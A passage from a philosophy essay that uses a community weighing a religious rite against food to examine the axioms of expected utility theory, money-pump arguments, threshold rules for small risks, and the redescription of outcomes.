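The list never has to be longer than the number of outcomes minus one. With four outcomes, we can picture the lotteries as points in a triangular pyramid with an outcome at each corner. The first utility function divides the pyramid into flat sheets of equally good lotteries, the second divides each sheet into lines, and the third divides each line into points, leaving no ties. The absolutist needs only two functions because she is indifferent between 0.5 KF + 0.5 DH and 0.5 KH + 0.5 DF, which both give even chances of the rite and of food. A believer who likes having the rite and food together could use a third function to favor the first lottery.

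We can also keep a single utility function if we allow infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The rite could be worth 1 and food an infinitesimal. Rizza gives a large family of simple utility functions for the lexical ordering of the plane.

### Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

If continuity is only a technical assumption, the absolutist is as coherent as anyone. Blume and colleagues cite the economist Marcel Richter's view that theorists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave. They also point out that it is an odd axiom, because it requires a certain probability to exist without specifying its value.

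This makes violations of continuity hard to detect. No finite number of refusals can establish one, whereas three choices can reveal a cycle. If the absolutist refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-million risk to the rite, she might still accept one with a one-in-a-billion risk, and if she refuses that too, she might accept a smaller risk still.

It is also hard to show that she would lose by her own standards. Every trade she accepts gives her something she ranks higher, and her ranking has no cycles, so nobody can lead her back to where she started with less grain. She might give up the whole harvest for a tiny increase in the chance of the rite, but she wants that increase more than the grain. This helps explain why Gustafsson could find only something close to a money pump for continuity.

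People who aren't zealots can have lexical priorities too. Blume and colleagues describe an investor, taken from the economist John Chipman, who first minimizes the chance of ruin and then, among options with the same chance of ruin, maximizes expected wealth. Her preferences have the same form as the absolutist's, with solvency in place of the rite. Some philosophers defend a similar rule for environmental policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that continuity would allow a policy with some chance of climate catastrophe, provided the chance was low enough and the policy was likely enough to bring some social gain. Bartha and DesRoches reject such trades and use lexical utilities to make the precautionary principle precise.

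The main argument on the other side is that people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. This is good evidence that people don't give their lives lexical priority over money, whatever they say. It doesn't show that someone who did give her life that priority, and so didn't cross, would be making a mistake.

H. Orri Stefánsson raises a more direct objection to lexical utilities (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When the thing to avoid comes in degrees, as it does in public health, the theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences. Suppose the rite uses a thousand candles and each one counts under the doctrine. The absolutist would let people starve rather than leave the thousandth candle unlit. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied to Stefánsson in 2025, and the dispute continues. But the candle case is disturbing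 because a candle matters so much less than a famine. That is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and it doesn't show that any of the absolutist's preferences conflict.

Anyone who regards continuity as a requirement can reject the absolutist, but must also reject an absolute humanitarian, who would never accept any risk of hunger for the sake of the rite. Continuity does not depend on what the outcomes are, so swapping KH and DF turns the absolutist's violation into the humanitarian's.

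### How close a finite weight comes

A believer who values the rite at W units and food at 1 unit has a breaking point of 1 − 1/W, so she will accept at most a 1/W risk of losing the rite to turn certain hunger into certain food. That limit is 1 in 100 when W = 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 when W = 1,000,000. If every gamble she is offered carries a larger risk, she refuses them all, just as the absolutist does.

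The match extends to other choices. If two lotteries' chances of the rite differ by more than 1/W, that difference is worth more than 1 unit to her. Food can never make up more than 1 unit, so she prefers the lottery with the better chance of the rite. If the chances are equal, she prefers the one with the better food prospects. For any finite set of lotteries, we can therefore reproduce the absolutist's ranking exactly by choosing a finite W greater than 1 divided by the smallest nonzero difference in the chance of the rite. If the community can only estimate that chance to the nearest percentage point, W = 101 is enough.

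We have to know the set of lotteries before choosing the weight, because for any W there is some risk small enough that the weighted believer would accept it and the absolutist would not. With W = 1,000,000, for example, the two disagree about a risk of one in two million. If the community never faces a choice that depends on so small a risk, nobody will see the two act differently.

The calculation also assumes a limit on how much food can be worth. If each of a thousand people's meals counted as a full unit, W would have to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect, and if the number of people were unlimited, no finite W would be large enough. Martin Smith discusses a well-known example, the principle that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of an innocent person. If every headache adds the same amount of disutility, only an infinite disutility for death can support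 the principle.

But the headaches need not all count equally. If the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on, any number of them adds up to less than 1. Someone with these utilities satisfies all four axioms. She ranks a death that counts for 1 as worse than any number of headaches, yet she would still accept a small risk of death to prevent enough of them. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) also relies on orthodox expected utility theory, and argues that the theory gives moral absolutists an answer to critics who say they cannot deal with risk.

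It therefore makes little difference to the dogmatist whether continuity is a requirement. If it is, she can't be an absolutist, but she can choose a W of one trillion and live almost exactly as an absolutist would.

### What the absolute rule demands

The other three axioms still constrain the absolutist, and independence is especially demanding. Under independence, she can't always refuse to trade a guaranteed rite for food but be willing to bargain once the rite's chances have fallen to about half.

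Independence rules this out. Suppose she refuses to exchange a guaranteed rite with hunger for food and a 99% chance of the rite, so that KH ≻ 0.99 KF + 0.01 DF. Now add a 50% chance of a flood that leads to DH whatever she chooses. Independence requires

0.5 KH + 0.5 DH ≻ 0.495 KF + 0.005 DF + 0.5 DH.

She must therefore give up a 50% chance of food to raise the chance of the rite from 49.5% to 50%. If she refuses the original exchange at any odds, she must make the same sacrifice even to raise the chance of the rite by a millionth of a percentage point or less.

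Under the full lexical ordering, the absolutist must even prefer certain hunger with a 50.0000001% chance of the rite to certain food with a 50% chance of it. No amount of food can compensate for even the smallest loss in the rite's probability. Food matters for its own sake only when two plans give the rite exactly the same chance. Such ties would be rare, since a farmer who weeds a field could have spent the hour checking the temple roof. The absolutist may still send him to the field, because a starving community cannot keep a rite for long, but she then values the food as a means of keeping the rite.

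The problem remains if ordered lists replace infinite utilities. Martin Smith imagines driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, at a one-in-100-million risk of killing someone on the way. If life has lexical priority, the driver must stay at home, no matter how many headaches the painkillers would relieve. Experiments can test whether people who call a value sacred actually choose this way.

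### Ignoring small risks

The natural solution is to ignore a risk when it is small enough. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) argue that this leads to contradictory verdicts for any theory that prohibits a kind of action, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the alternatives.

Tarsney recounts their main example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You accept a theory on which you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to defend others but must never kill someone who threatens them innocently, and you don't know whether the skiers realize they will cause avalanches. Suppose the prohibition applies only when the chance of innocence is above some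 threshold, and each skier's chance is just below it. Then you ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both.

Michael Huemer gives numbers for a similar case in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. In his example, a court may punish people only if their chance of innocence is at most 5%, and two defendants each have a 4% chance. Each conviction is permissible on its own, but convicting both carries a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of punishing at least one innocent person, which exceeds the limit. Huemer finds the alternatives to a threshold no better. If the absolutist tolerates no risk, courts can never punish anyone. If the prohibition applies only when she is certain of breaking it, it will almost never apply.

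For the rite, we can show that a threshold breaks the axioms themselves. Suppose a believer ignores any difference of less than five percentage points in the chance of the rite and lets food decide. She is considering three plans:

| Plan | Chance of the rite | Chance of food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 96% | 50% |
| C | 92% | 100% |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because the rite loses only four points at each step. But A is eight points better than C for the rite, so she prefers A to C, and her preferences form a cycle.

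She could instead set a limit on the total risk, choosing between plans by food if both keep the risk within 5% and by the chance of the rite if both exceed it. Her preferences would then violate independence. She would prefer food with a 96% chance of the rite to hunger with a guaranteed rite. But if we add a 50% chance of the flood to both plans, the chances of the rite fall to 48% and 50%. Both plans now exceed the limit, so she would choose hunger with the 50% chance.

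A finite weight avoids these reversals because the risk a believer accepts depends on what she gets for it. With W = 20, she will accept a risk of up to 5% for a year's food. At a 4% risk, her expected loss is 0.8 units and her gain is 1. If she faces the same choice in two separate years, and the rite and the food count the same each year, her expected loss from accepting both risks is 1.6 units and her gain is 2. She therefore approves of the two gambles together as well as separately.

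Some defenders of absolutism have tried to save the threshold by arguing that a prohibition on killing protects each person separately. On their view, each skier can complain only of his own chance of being an innocent victim, so it is a mistake to add the two chances together. This answer is reasonable for skiers and defendants, but it helps less if a believer's doctrine protects a rite rather than the people who might object to its loss.

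Tarsney derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than anything else, and breaking one is worse than anything else. If you made no promise, you would enjoy the game more than painting. Painting dominates the game exactly when the chance that you promised is at least 50%. Below 50%, painting doesn't dominate because the game gives you a better chance of an outcome at least as good as going to the game without breaking a promise.

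This explains where a threshold could come from, but Tarsney admits that 50% seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter principles. For the skiers, he applies the threshold to each choice separately and not to the pair, even if one bullet could hit both. But if you can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and the combined risk is too high. You may therefore kill both skiers with one bullet only if you could also have shot each of them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of his view.

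What a threshold lets us ignore also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Martin Smith imagines a huge pile of painkillers that includes ten poisoned pills. The chance of picking a poisoned pill may be above the threshold while the chance of picking any particular one is below it. If we list the ten separately, we can ignore every one of them. If we list the harmless pills separately too, we ignore every possible result and have no basis for evaluating the choice.

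Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not, however many pills there are. Dividing the poisoned pills into ten cases makes each case less probable but no more abnormal. In the case of the rite, this proposal would let an absolutist ignore the chance that a sound temple collapses, but not an equally small chance that the priests draw the wrong lot. She would then treat two plans differently even if they gave the same outcomes the same probabilities, so her preferences would no longer be a ranking of lotteries, which is what the four axioms apply to.

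Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends absolutism without giving up that framework. He generally keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but allows violations of continuity and completeness. He argues that a theory's trouble with risk comes from how it measures and compares the things it values, whatever those things are. A doctrine that put feeding people above everything else, at any odds, would have to choose between giving that goal a finite weight and accepting unlimited sacrifice for it, just as the doctrine that demands the rite does.

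## When preferences conflict, does consistency say which one to give up?

The believers described so far never contradict themselves, so consistency gives them nothing to repair. Another member of the community does contradict herself. In a famine year she is weighing three plans. Two are familiar: KH (the full rite, and hunger) and DF (no rite, and food for everyone). The third, S, is a compromise in which the priests shorten the rite and the grain they save feeds half the people. She has these preferences:

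- KH ≻ DF, because the rite matters more to her than food.
- DF ≻ S, because she thinks a shortened rite insults the god, and half the people would still go hungry.
- S ≻ KH, because half the people would eat and the god would still receive something.

She could defend each preference on its own, but together they form a cycle.

### How the money pump works

Suppose the community is on course for KH, and a merchant can switch it to another plan for one coin. The believer likes to keep her coins, but she cares more about the difference between any two plans than about one coin.

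1. The merchant offers to replace KH with S. She prefers S, so she pays a coin.
2. He offers to replace S with DF. She prefers DF, so she pays a second coin.
3. He offers to replace DF with KH. She prefers KH, so she pays a third.

The community is back on course for KH, she has three fewer coins, and the merchant can start again.

This only works if she doesn't look ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers what happens if the believer knows all the offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with KH and three coins down. Refusing it would leave her with S and one coin down, which she prefers. She therefore buys S for one coin and stops, with a plan she likes better than the one she had.

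Gustafsson responds by rearranging the offers so that looking ahead leads her into the loss. The community is again on course for KH. The merchant first offers to go away for one coin. If she refuses, he offers to replace KH with DF for free, and if she refuses that, to replace KH with S for free. She reasons backward. She would accept the last offer because she prefers S to KH. Refusing DF would therefore get her S, so she would accept DF, which she prefers to S. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore get her DF, and she would rather have KH and lose a coin. So she pays the merchant to keep a plan she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the loss to more than $1,000,000.

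Few people will ever meet such a merchant, but Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. Someone with these preferences might also insist that KH after a refused offer is a different outcome from plain KH, but whether this defense works depends on how finely we may describe outcomes.

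The merchant can't do this to a believer with a doctrine-first ordering. Suppose the one who gives the rite 100 units and food 1 unit also gives half credit for a shortened rite and for feeding half the people. She scores KH at 100, S at 50.5 and DF at 1, and a coin is worth 0.1 units to her. If the community is on course for KH, she refuses everything the merchant offers. If it is on course for DF, he can sell her S and then KH, but nothing after that. She accepts only trades that raise her score even after the fee, so, like the absolutist, she can never end up back where she started with less money. She would pay up to 990 coins to move from DF to KH, so the merchant might grow rich from her trades, but she would value what she bought more than the coins she spent.

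### Three ways to break the cycle

The first believer can get rid of her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences.

| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking | Does she still prefer KH to DF? |
|---|---|---|
| KH ≻ DF | DF ≻ S ≻ KH | No |
| DF ≻ S | S ≻ KH ≻ DF | Yes |
| S ≻ KH | KH ≻ DF ≻ S | Yes |

All three rankings are transitive, so the merchant can't profit from any of them through a cycle of trades. As with the pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, avoiding the loss doesn't determine which ranking to adopt.

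Two of the three repairs keep the doctrinal preference, KH ≻ DF. This gives it no special advantage, because the same is true of the other two preferences. She could also reverse two preferences, which gives three more rankings, and KH is above DF in only one of those. KH is therefore above DF in three of the six possible rankings.

A milder repair would be to become indifferent between KH and DF. But she would still have DF ≻ S ≻ KH, so transitivity would require DF ≻ KH, and her indifference would violate it. However, the ordinary money pump would no longer work on her. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, so it is not enough to defend transitivity. He thinks the most interesting attempt to cover the other cases is Gustafsson's 2010 extension, which replaces the three options with lotteries.

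She could also stop comparing KH and DF altogether. This violates both completeness and transitivity, but Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither. He thinks a weaker condition is enough, namely that a chain of preferences must never lead back to its start if any link in it is strict. She can satisfy this condition by giving up the comparison between KH and DF, between DF and S, or between S and KH, so she still has the same three options to choose from.

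### What the requirement forbids

John Broome has explained why requirements of this kind leave the choice open. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), he gives examples of what rationality requires, such as not having contradictory beliefs and not intending something you believe to be impossible. He holds that such requirements ordinarily have wide scope, which means that they govern a combination of attitudes and don't single out any one of them. We can see the difference by reading transitivity in two ways:

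- Wide scope: rationality requires that, *if you prefer KH to DF and DF to S, then you prefer KH to S*.
- Narrow scope: if you prefer KH to DF and DF to S, then rationality requires that *you prefer KH to S*.

On the wide reading, the believer can comply by coming to prefer KH to S, or by giving up one of the two preferences in the "if" clause. On the narrow reading, those two stay fixed and she must reverse the third, which seems to favor the doctrine. But the same rule applies to every other pair in her cycle. Because she prefers DF to S and S to KH, she must prefer DF to KH. Because she prefers S to KH and KH to DF, she must prefer S to DF. If she met all three requirements, she would reverse all three preferences and end up with a cycle in the opposite direction.

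Philosophers disagree about whether requirements of rationality in general have wide scope, but Dietrich, Staras and Sugden's *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2019) calls it uncontroversial that the main requirements of choice theory do. In their model, the rule against cycles is a list of attitudes that nobody may hold all at once, so a person satisfies it by lacking any one of them. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* examines Broome's further thesis that the choice between wide and narrow scope makes no difference to who is fully rational. The believer's three repairs fit that thesis, since each new ranking satisfies transitivity on both readings.

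Dietrich and colleagues also ask whether someone like her could reason her way out of the cycle. On Broome's account, conscious reasoning forms new attitudes from old ones and never removes any. They prove that such reasoning can't guarantee that a person satisfies a consistency requirement, because someone who violates one has to lose an attitude to satisfy it. If the believer reasons from KH ≻ DF and DF ≻ S to KH ≻ S, she adds that preference to her old preference for S over KH. She can conclude that she *ought* to stop preferring S to KH, but this only adds a belief and doesn't remove the preference.

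Something less deliberate than reasoning has to remove the attitude. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that an attitude may fade once its grounds have gone, or that an explicit attitude may displace an implicit one. If the second happens, a doctrine someone recites every week probably has an advantage over a sympathy they have barely noticed. The theorem by Dietrich and colleagues depends on Broome's account of reasoning. Other theories allow reasoning to remove attitudes, but some of them leave people free to choose which one to remove.

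### Rules for choosing a repair

The consistency requirement doesn't determine which preference to give up, so we might add a rule that does. One natural rule is to change as few preferences as possible. This doesn't narrow down the repairs for the believer's three plans, because each repair in the table changes one preference.

With more plans the rule can give an answer, but the answer depends on which plans we list. Suppose the priests propose a second compromise, T, with a still shorter rite and food for three quarters of the people, and she ranks it, like S, below DF but above KH. She now has two cycles, one through S and one through T, and her doctrinal preference, KH ≻ DF, belongs to both. Reversing it breaks both cycles, while any other repair takes at least two changes, so the rule requires her to give it up. Now suppose that instead of T we list two versions of DF, one in which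 everyone eats bread and one in which everyone eats porridge, and that she ranks both below KH and above S. She again has two cycles, but now they share S ≻ KH, so she must reverse that preference and can keep the doctrinal one, even though her attitude to the rite is the same in both cases.

Another rule is to keep the strongest preferences and reverse the weakest. No utility function represents a cycle, so we need some other measure of strength, such as the most she would pay for each change of plan. Suppose she would pay 500 coins to replace DF with KH, 20 coins to replace S with DF, and 5 coins to replace KH with S. The rule reverses the last preference and gives her the ranking KH ≻ DF ≻ S, with the full rite at the top. The doctrinal preference would survive even if it were only the second strongest, because the rule reverses only the weakest of the three.

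She could instead keep her most settled preferences, meaning those that have changed least over the years or that she is least likely to give up after an argument. This rule protects a dogmatic commitment almost by definition. If her sympathy for the hungry depends on what she sees and hears, it will vary and so count as less settled, and she would keep the doctrine *because* she refuses to reconsider it.

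Neither of the last two rules favors religion as such, since both would preserve a preference for feeding people if that were her firmest. But resolving conflicts among people's wishes by strength or stability is likely to favor firmly held doctrines.

### Does she have to be coherent at all?

So far we have assumed that she must repair her preferences somehow. Some writers on AI go further and claim that this follows from theorems. On their view, the theorems prove that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure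 losses, but they constrain a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that people who violate the axioms will lose out. Thornley argues that they depend on substantive assumptions about how a person chooses, some of which we can reasonably doubt. One critic who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, arguing that the theorems are real and bear on coherent action. The critic also found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a capable and economically useful system that lacks it.

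Thornley's case is strongest against completeness. It does little to defend the believer with cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume that she can compare everything. To defend her, we would need a bolder view, such as the claim in Baumann (2022), *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases.

The completeness dispute matters more to a member of the community who can't decide between KH and DF. She would still be undecided if KH came with an extra coin, whereas an indifferent person would then choose KH. Philosophers call her lack of preference a preferential gap. The merchant offers her DF in exchange for her KH, and then offers KH back for DF and a fee of one coin. She has no preference against either trade, so she might accept both and end up with KH and one coin fewer.

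Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once the agent has given up KH, she refuses to buy it back for a coin. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer KH minus a coin to DF.

Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what a person can still get, so that KH, once she has given it up, is a sunk cost. On that assumption he constructs a series of offers that compels her to pay. The community is on course for KH, and the merchant makes four offers in turn, moving to the next if she refuses:

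1. He will go away for one coin.
2. He will go away for two coins.
3. He will replace KH with DF for free.
4. He will replace KH with DF for one coin.

At the fourth offer she might choose either way, so refusing the third could leave her with DF and one coin down, and could not get her anything she prefers to DF. If she is cautious, she accepts the third. The second offer is then a choice between DF and KH with two coins down, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her two coins instead of one, and could not get her anything she prefers, so she pays one coin at once. Under Thornley's policy she could safely refuse all four offers. The disagreement is about whether she may take into account what she has already turned down.

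John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. They imagine choosing a pizza together, where each can veto any change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three and Lorell likes it best. If they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes a change to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want. After the contract, the pair acts on a complete ranking.

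Thornley replied that agents who look ahead don't need the contract. They can avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good by everyone's ranking and better by someone's. Agents who don't look ahead won't notice what they are missing, so they won't feel pressure to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can think about the future without knowing which trades it will meet. Thornley thinks such an agent can plan with probabilities instead. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) then set out formal conditions under which an agent with gaps never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A commenter on the paper objected that such an agent merely settles its open comparisons at the start.

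If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the undecided member of the community has a reason to settle how KH compares with DF, but she could settle it either way. In the pizza contract, the result depends on what the two parties already like and which trades they expect. Likewise, if a believer and a humanitarian each held a veto over the community's plans, a contract between them could rank the rite above food or food above the rite.

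Katja Grace asks the more basic question of whether an incoherent person has any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose someone values an apple at both $1 and $2. She will accept $1 for an apple and give $2 for one, so by her own valuations $1 is as good as $2, and similar steps can make almost anything as good as anything else. She can then conclude that making her preferences more coherent would be an improvement, but also that making them less coherent would be. Grace grants that slightly incoherent people don't seem to value everything equally, and that people seem to grow more coherent with time, but she wants an explanation of why coherence should prevail.

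The question arises for the believer once the merchant has three of her coins. Compared directly, KH with three fewer coins is worse than KH. But she got there by three changes that each seemed to her an improvement at the time. Why should one loss count for more than three gains? Part of the answer is that the three gains add up to an overall gain only if her preferences are transitive, and they aren't. The direct comparison is the only one she makes between where she started and where she ended.

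That gives her a reason to regret the trades, but not necessarily to change her preferences. Any repair will lead her to make some choices that are worse by her present standards. If she adopts the ranking KH ≻ DF ≻ S, she will choose KH over S, though she now prefers S. If she never meets the merchant, the repair won't prevent any loss.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* doubts that an agent who considers one trade at a time would mind going around in circles, since every trade gives it something it prefers. The commenter expects capable agents to avoid cycles because an outside process, such as training or selection, has penalized their losses. Such a process could break the believer's cycle even if she saw no reason to break it. But the merchant can't pump money out of someone who ranks the plans DF ≻ S ≻ KH, S ≻ KH ≻ DF or KH ≻ DF ≻ S, so penalties for those losses alone would not favor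 any of the three rankings over the others.

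## Do the requirements hide content in how outcomes are described?

The believer with cyclic preferences could also deny that she has a cycle. When the merchant sells KH back to her, she could say it isn't the KH she started with. The community has now chosen the rite over an offer of food for everyone, and she values a rite kept despite such an offer more than one kept out of habit. If these are different outcomes, her preferences don't form a cycle. The axioms don't determine whether they are different, because they apply to whatever list of outcomes we start with. John Broome argues from this that consistency requirements don't constrain people's choices at all unless we add judgments about what it is rational to care about.

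### Maurice stays at home

Broome gives the example of a traveler called Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out the case in symbols. Maurice prefers staying home (H) to visiting Rome (R), Rome to mountaineering (M), and mountaineering to staying home, so his preferences form the cycle H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice explains that turning down mountaineering to stay home would make him look like a coward, whereas turning down Rome would not. He therefore splits "home" into two outcomes: H(R), home having turned down Rome, and H(M), home having turned down mountaineering. His ranking is now H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M), which has no cycle.

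We often accept explanations like this. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, she takes the small one, because her host will get whichever she leaves. Taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves the host the small one, so it makes sense to count it as two outcomes. Sen also describes someone who would accept an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about the host from the second offer.

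### How any set of choices can pass

The trouble is that the same method works for everyone, with or without a good explanation. Take the believer's three plans, the full rite with hunger (KH), food without the rite (DF) and the compromise (S). Suppose we treat each plan as a different outcome depending on what she turned down to get it. We then have six outcomes, and each of them figures in only one choice. Give the one she chooses a score of 1 and the one she rejects a score of 0:

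| Choice | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KH or DF | KH, having turned down DF | DF, having turned down KH |
| DF or S | DF, having turned down S | S, having turned down DF |
| S or KH | S, having turned down KH | KH, having turned down S |

If we treat these scores as utilities, she satisfies all four axioms. If she had chosen differently in any row, we could swap the 1 and the 0 in that row and she would still satisfy them. With four outcomes, all 64 patterns of strict preference satisfy the axioms in this way, including the 40 with cycles.

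Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Decision theorists had worried about it before him. In 1975, the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that if we can always reinterpret outcomes to fit the axioms, the theory becomes empty both as a description of people's choices and as a standard for them (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

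The six outcomes make fifteen pairs, but the believer could face only three of these pairs as choices. Nobody can offer her a choice between KH having turned down DF and KH having turned down S, since what she turns down depends on what the offer was. Broome calls a preference *practical* if the person could face a choice between the two things. He claims that if every split is allowed, transitivity permits any pattern of practical preferences.

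### Which differences may count?

Broome suggests two ways to stop this. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it isn't rational to mind looking like a coward, H(R) and H(M) are the same outcome and Maurice's cycle returns. The second way lets Maurice split his outcomes as he likes but imposes a rational requirement of indifference, which forbids him to prefer H(R) to H(M) unless the difference between them justifies a preference. His ranking puts them at opposite ends, so he breaks the requirement.

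Either way, someone has to decide which differences it is irrational to care about. Sometimes this seems easy, as with the day of the week on which a pain falls, but it is always a judgment about a particular preference. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own, so she can't make such judgments. Broome concludes in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that she must either become an extreme Humean, who allows any pattern of preferences, or stop being a Humean.

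The cyclic believer raises the same difficulty. Someone who thinks the god values sacrifice will find it rational to prize the rite more because the community gave up food for it, and a skeptic will probably disagree. We can say that her preferences are cyclic only if we side with the skeptic about what makes a rite valuable.

A restriction on outcomes can even make the doctrine-first believer look inconsistent, though her ranking, KF ≻ KH ≻ DF ≻ DH, has no cycle. Suppose a critic rules that it is irrational to care about the rite for its own sake. By the principle of individuation, KF and DF are then one outcome, "fed", and KH and DH are another, "hungry". Her preference for KF over KH becomes a preference for fed over hungry, and her preference for KH over DF becomes a preference for hungry over fed, so the two preferences contradict each other.

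But suppose a priest rules instead that it is irrational to care about food for its own sake. KF and KH then both count as "kept", and DF and DH both count as "dropped". The humanitarian, who ranks the outcomes KF ≻ DF ≻ KH ≻ DH, now prefers kept to dropped (KF to DF) and also dropped to kept (DF to KH). Swapping KH and DF turns the critic's rule into the priest's and the believer's ranking into the humanitarian's. Transitivity is the same requirement in both cases, so who fails it depends on the rule about what is worth caring about.

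The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is misleading to call this inconsistency. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines an agent who prefers x to y although rationality requires her to be indifferent. She chooses x when she can, and will pay to get it. Under Broome's principle, or a similar one that Gustafsson adopts, she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz replies that she is doing exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that if anything is wrong, it is her desire. He would therefore allow every redescription. He accepts that any behavior will then fit the theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

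Schwarz's formulation is also clearer in the believer's case. If she is wrong to care about the rite, the critic can say so directly. Merging KF with DF and then accusing her of a contradiction only makes the same criticism look like a point of logic.

### Asking the believer

Another possibility is to allow only the splits that the person actually makes. James Dreier defends a view of this kind in *Rational preference* (1996). He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of what it would mean to turn mountaineering down. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, or had noticed but didn't care, then they are irrational, even if we could invent an excuse for him.

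Adrian Piper's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* gives a case in which the excuse is plainly false. Sylvester decides that being a rich dentist would make him happier than being a poet, but then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, which deeply troubles him. Saying that his priorities must have changed, so that he is still pursuing what he most wants, would ignore his regret about the cavities he won't fill. We would also have to say the same thing whatever he did.

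This approach gives transitivity some content without judging what is worth wanting, but it requires a lot of honesty and self-knowledge. Baccelli and Mongin prefer it to the other principles they compare, but they point out that a person may not draw the distinctions a theorist attributes to her, or may draw them and not care. They doubt that it would help to ask someone facing Allais's gambles whether winning nothing in one is a different outcome from winning nothing in the other.

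They also complain that redescriptions are often incomplete. One common defense of Allais's subjects is that winning nothing feels worse when you could have had a certain prize, because you regret the choice. But someone who feels regret should also feel it when she takes the certain prize and the gamble would have paid more. Similarly, if keeping the rite despite an offer of food makes the full rite more valuable to the cyclic believer, it should presumably add value to the shortened rite too. She may answer that it does, but not enough to make up for the insult to the god.

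Mamou objects that Dreier's test can miss good reasons. As Mamou reads it, Maurice passes if he would rank staying home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, even though he can never face that choice. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but only because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. She prefers mountaineering to staying home in any circumstances, so she fails the test. Yet her choices seem as reasonable as his. In her case, the outcome that needs to be divided is going to Rome, according to whether she could have stayed home.

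### Does decision theory have to choose the description?

Mamou thinks Broome tries to use decision theory to answer a question that lies outside it. An outcome is supposed to cover everything that matters to the person choosing, so anyone who calls preferences inconsistent assumes that the list of outcomes is complete.

Maurice can say that the list with one "home" is complete, or that the list with two is, but not both. His preferences are intransitive and irrational if the shorter list is complete, but not if the longer one is. Decision theory gives a definite verdict in each case, so transitivity isn't empty. Deciding which list is right belongs to a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to develop.

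An experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows what such a theory would have to settle. Subjects are told that a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies. Researchers usually call this inconsistent because the death tolls are the same under both descriptions. Mamou notes that this assumes people care only about the death tolls, and not about some difference between being saved and not dying.

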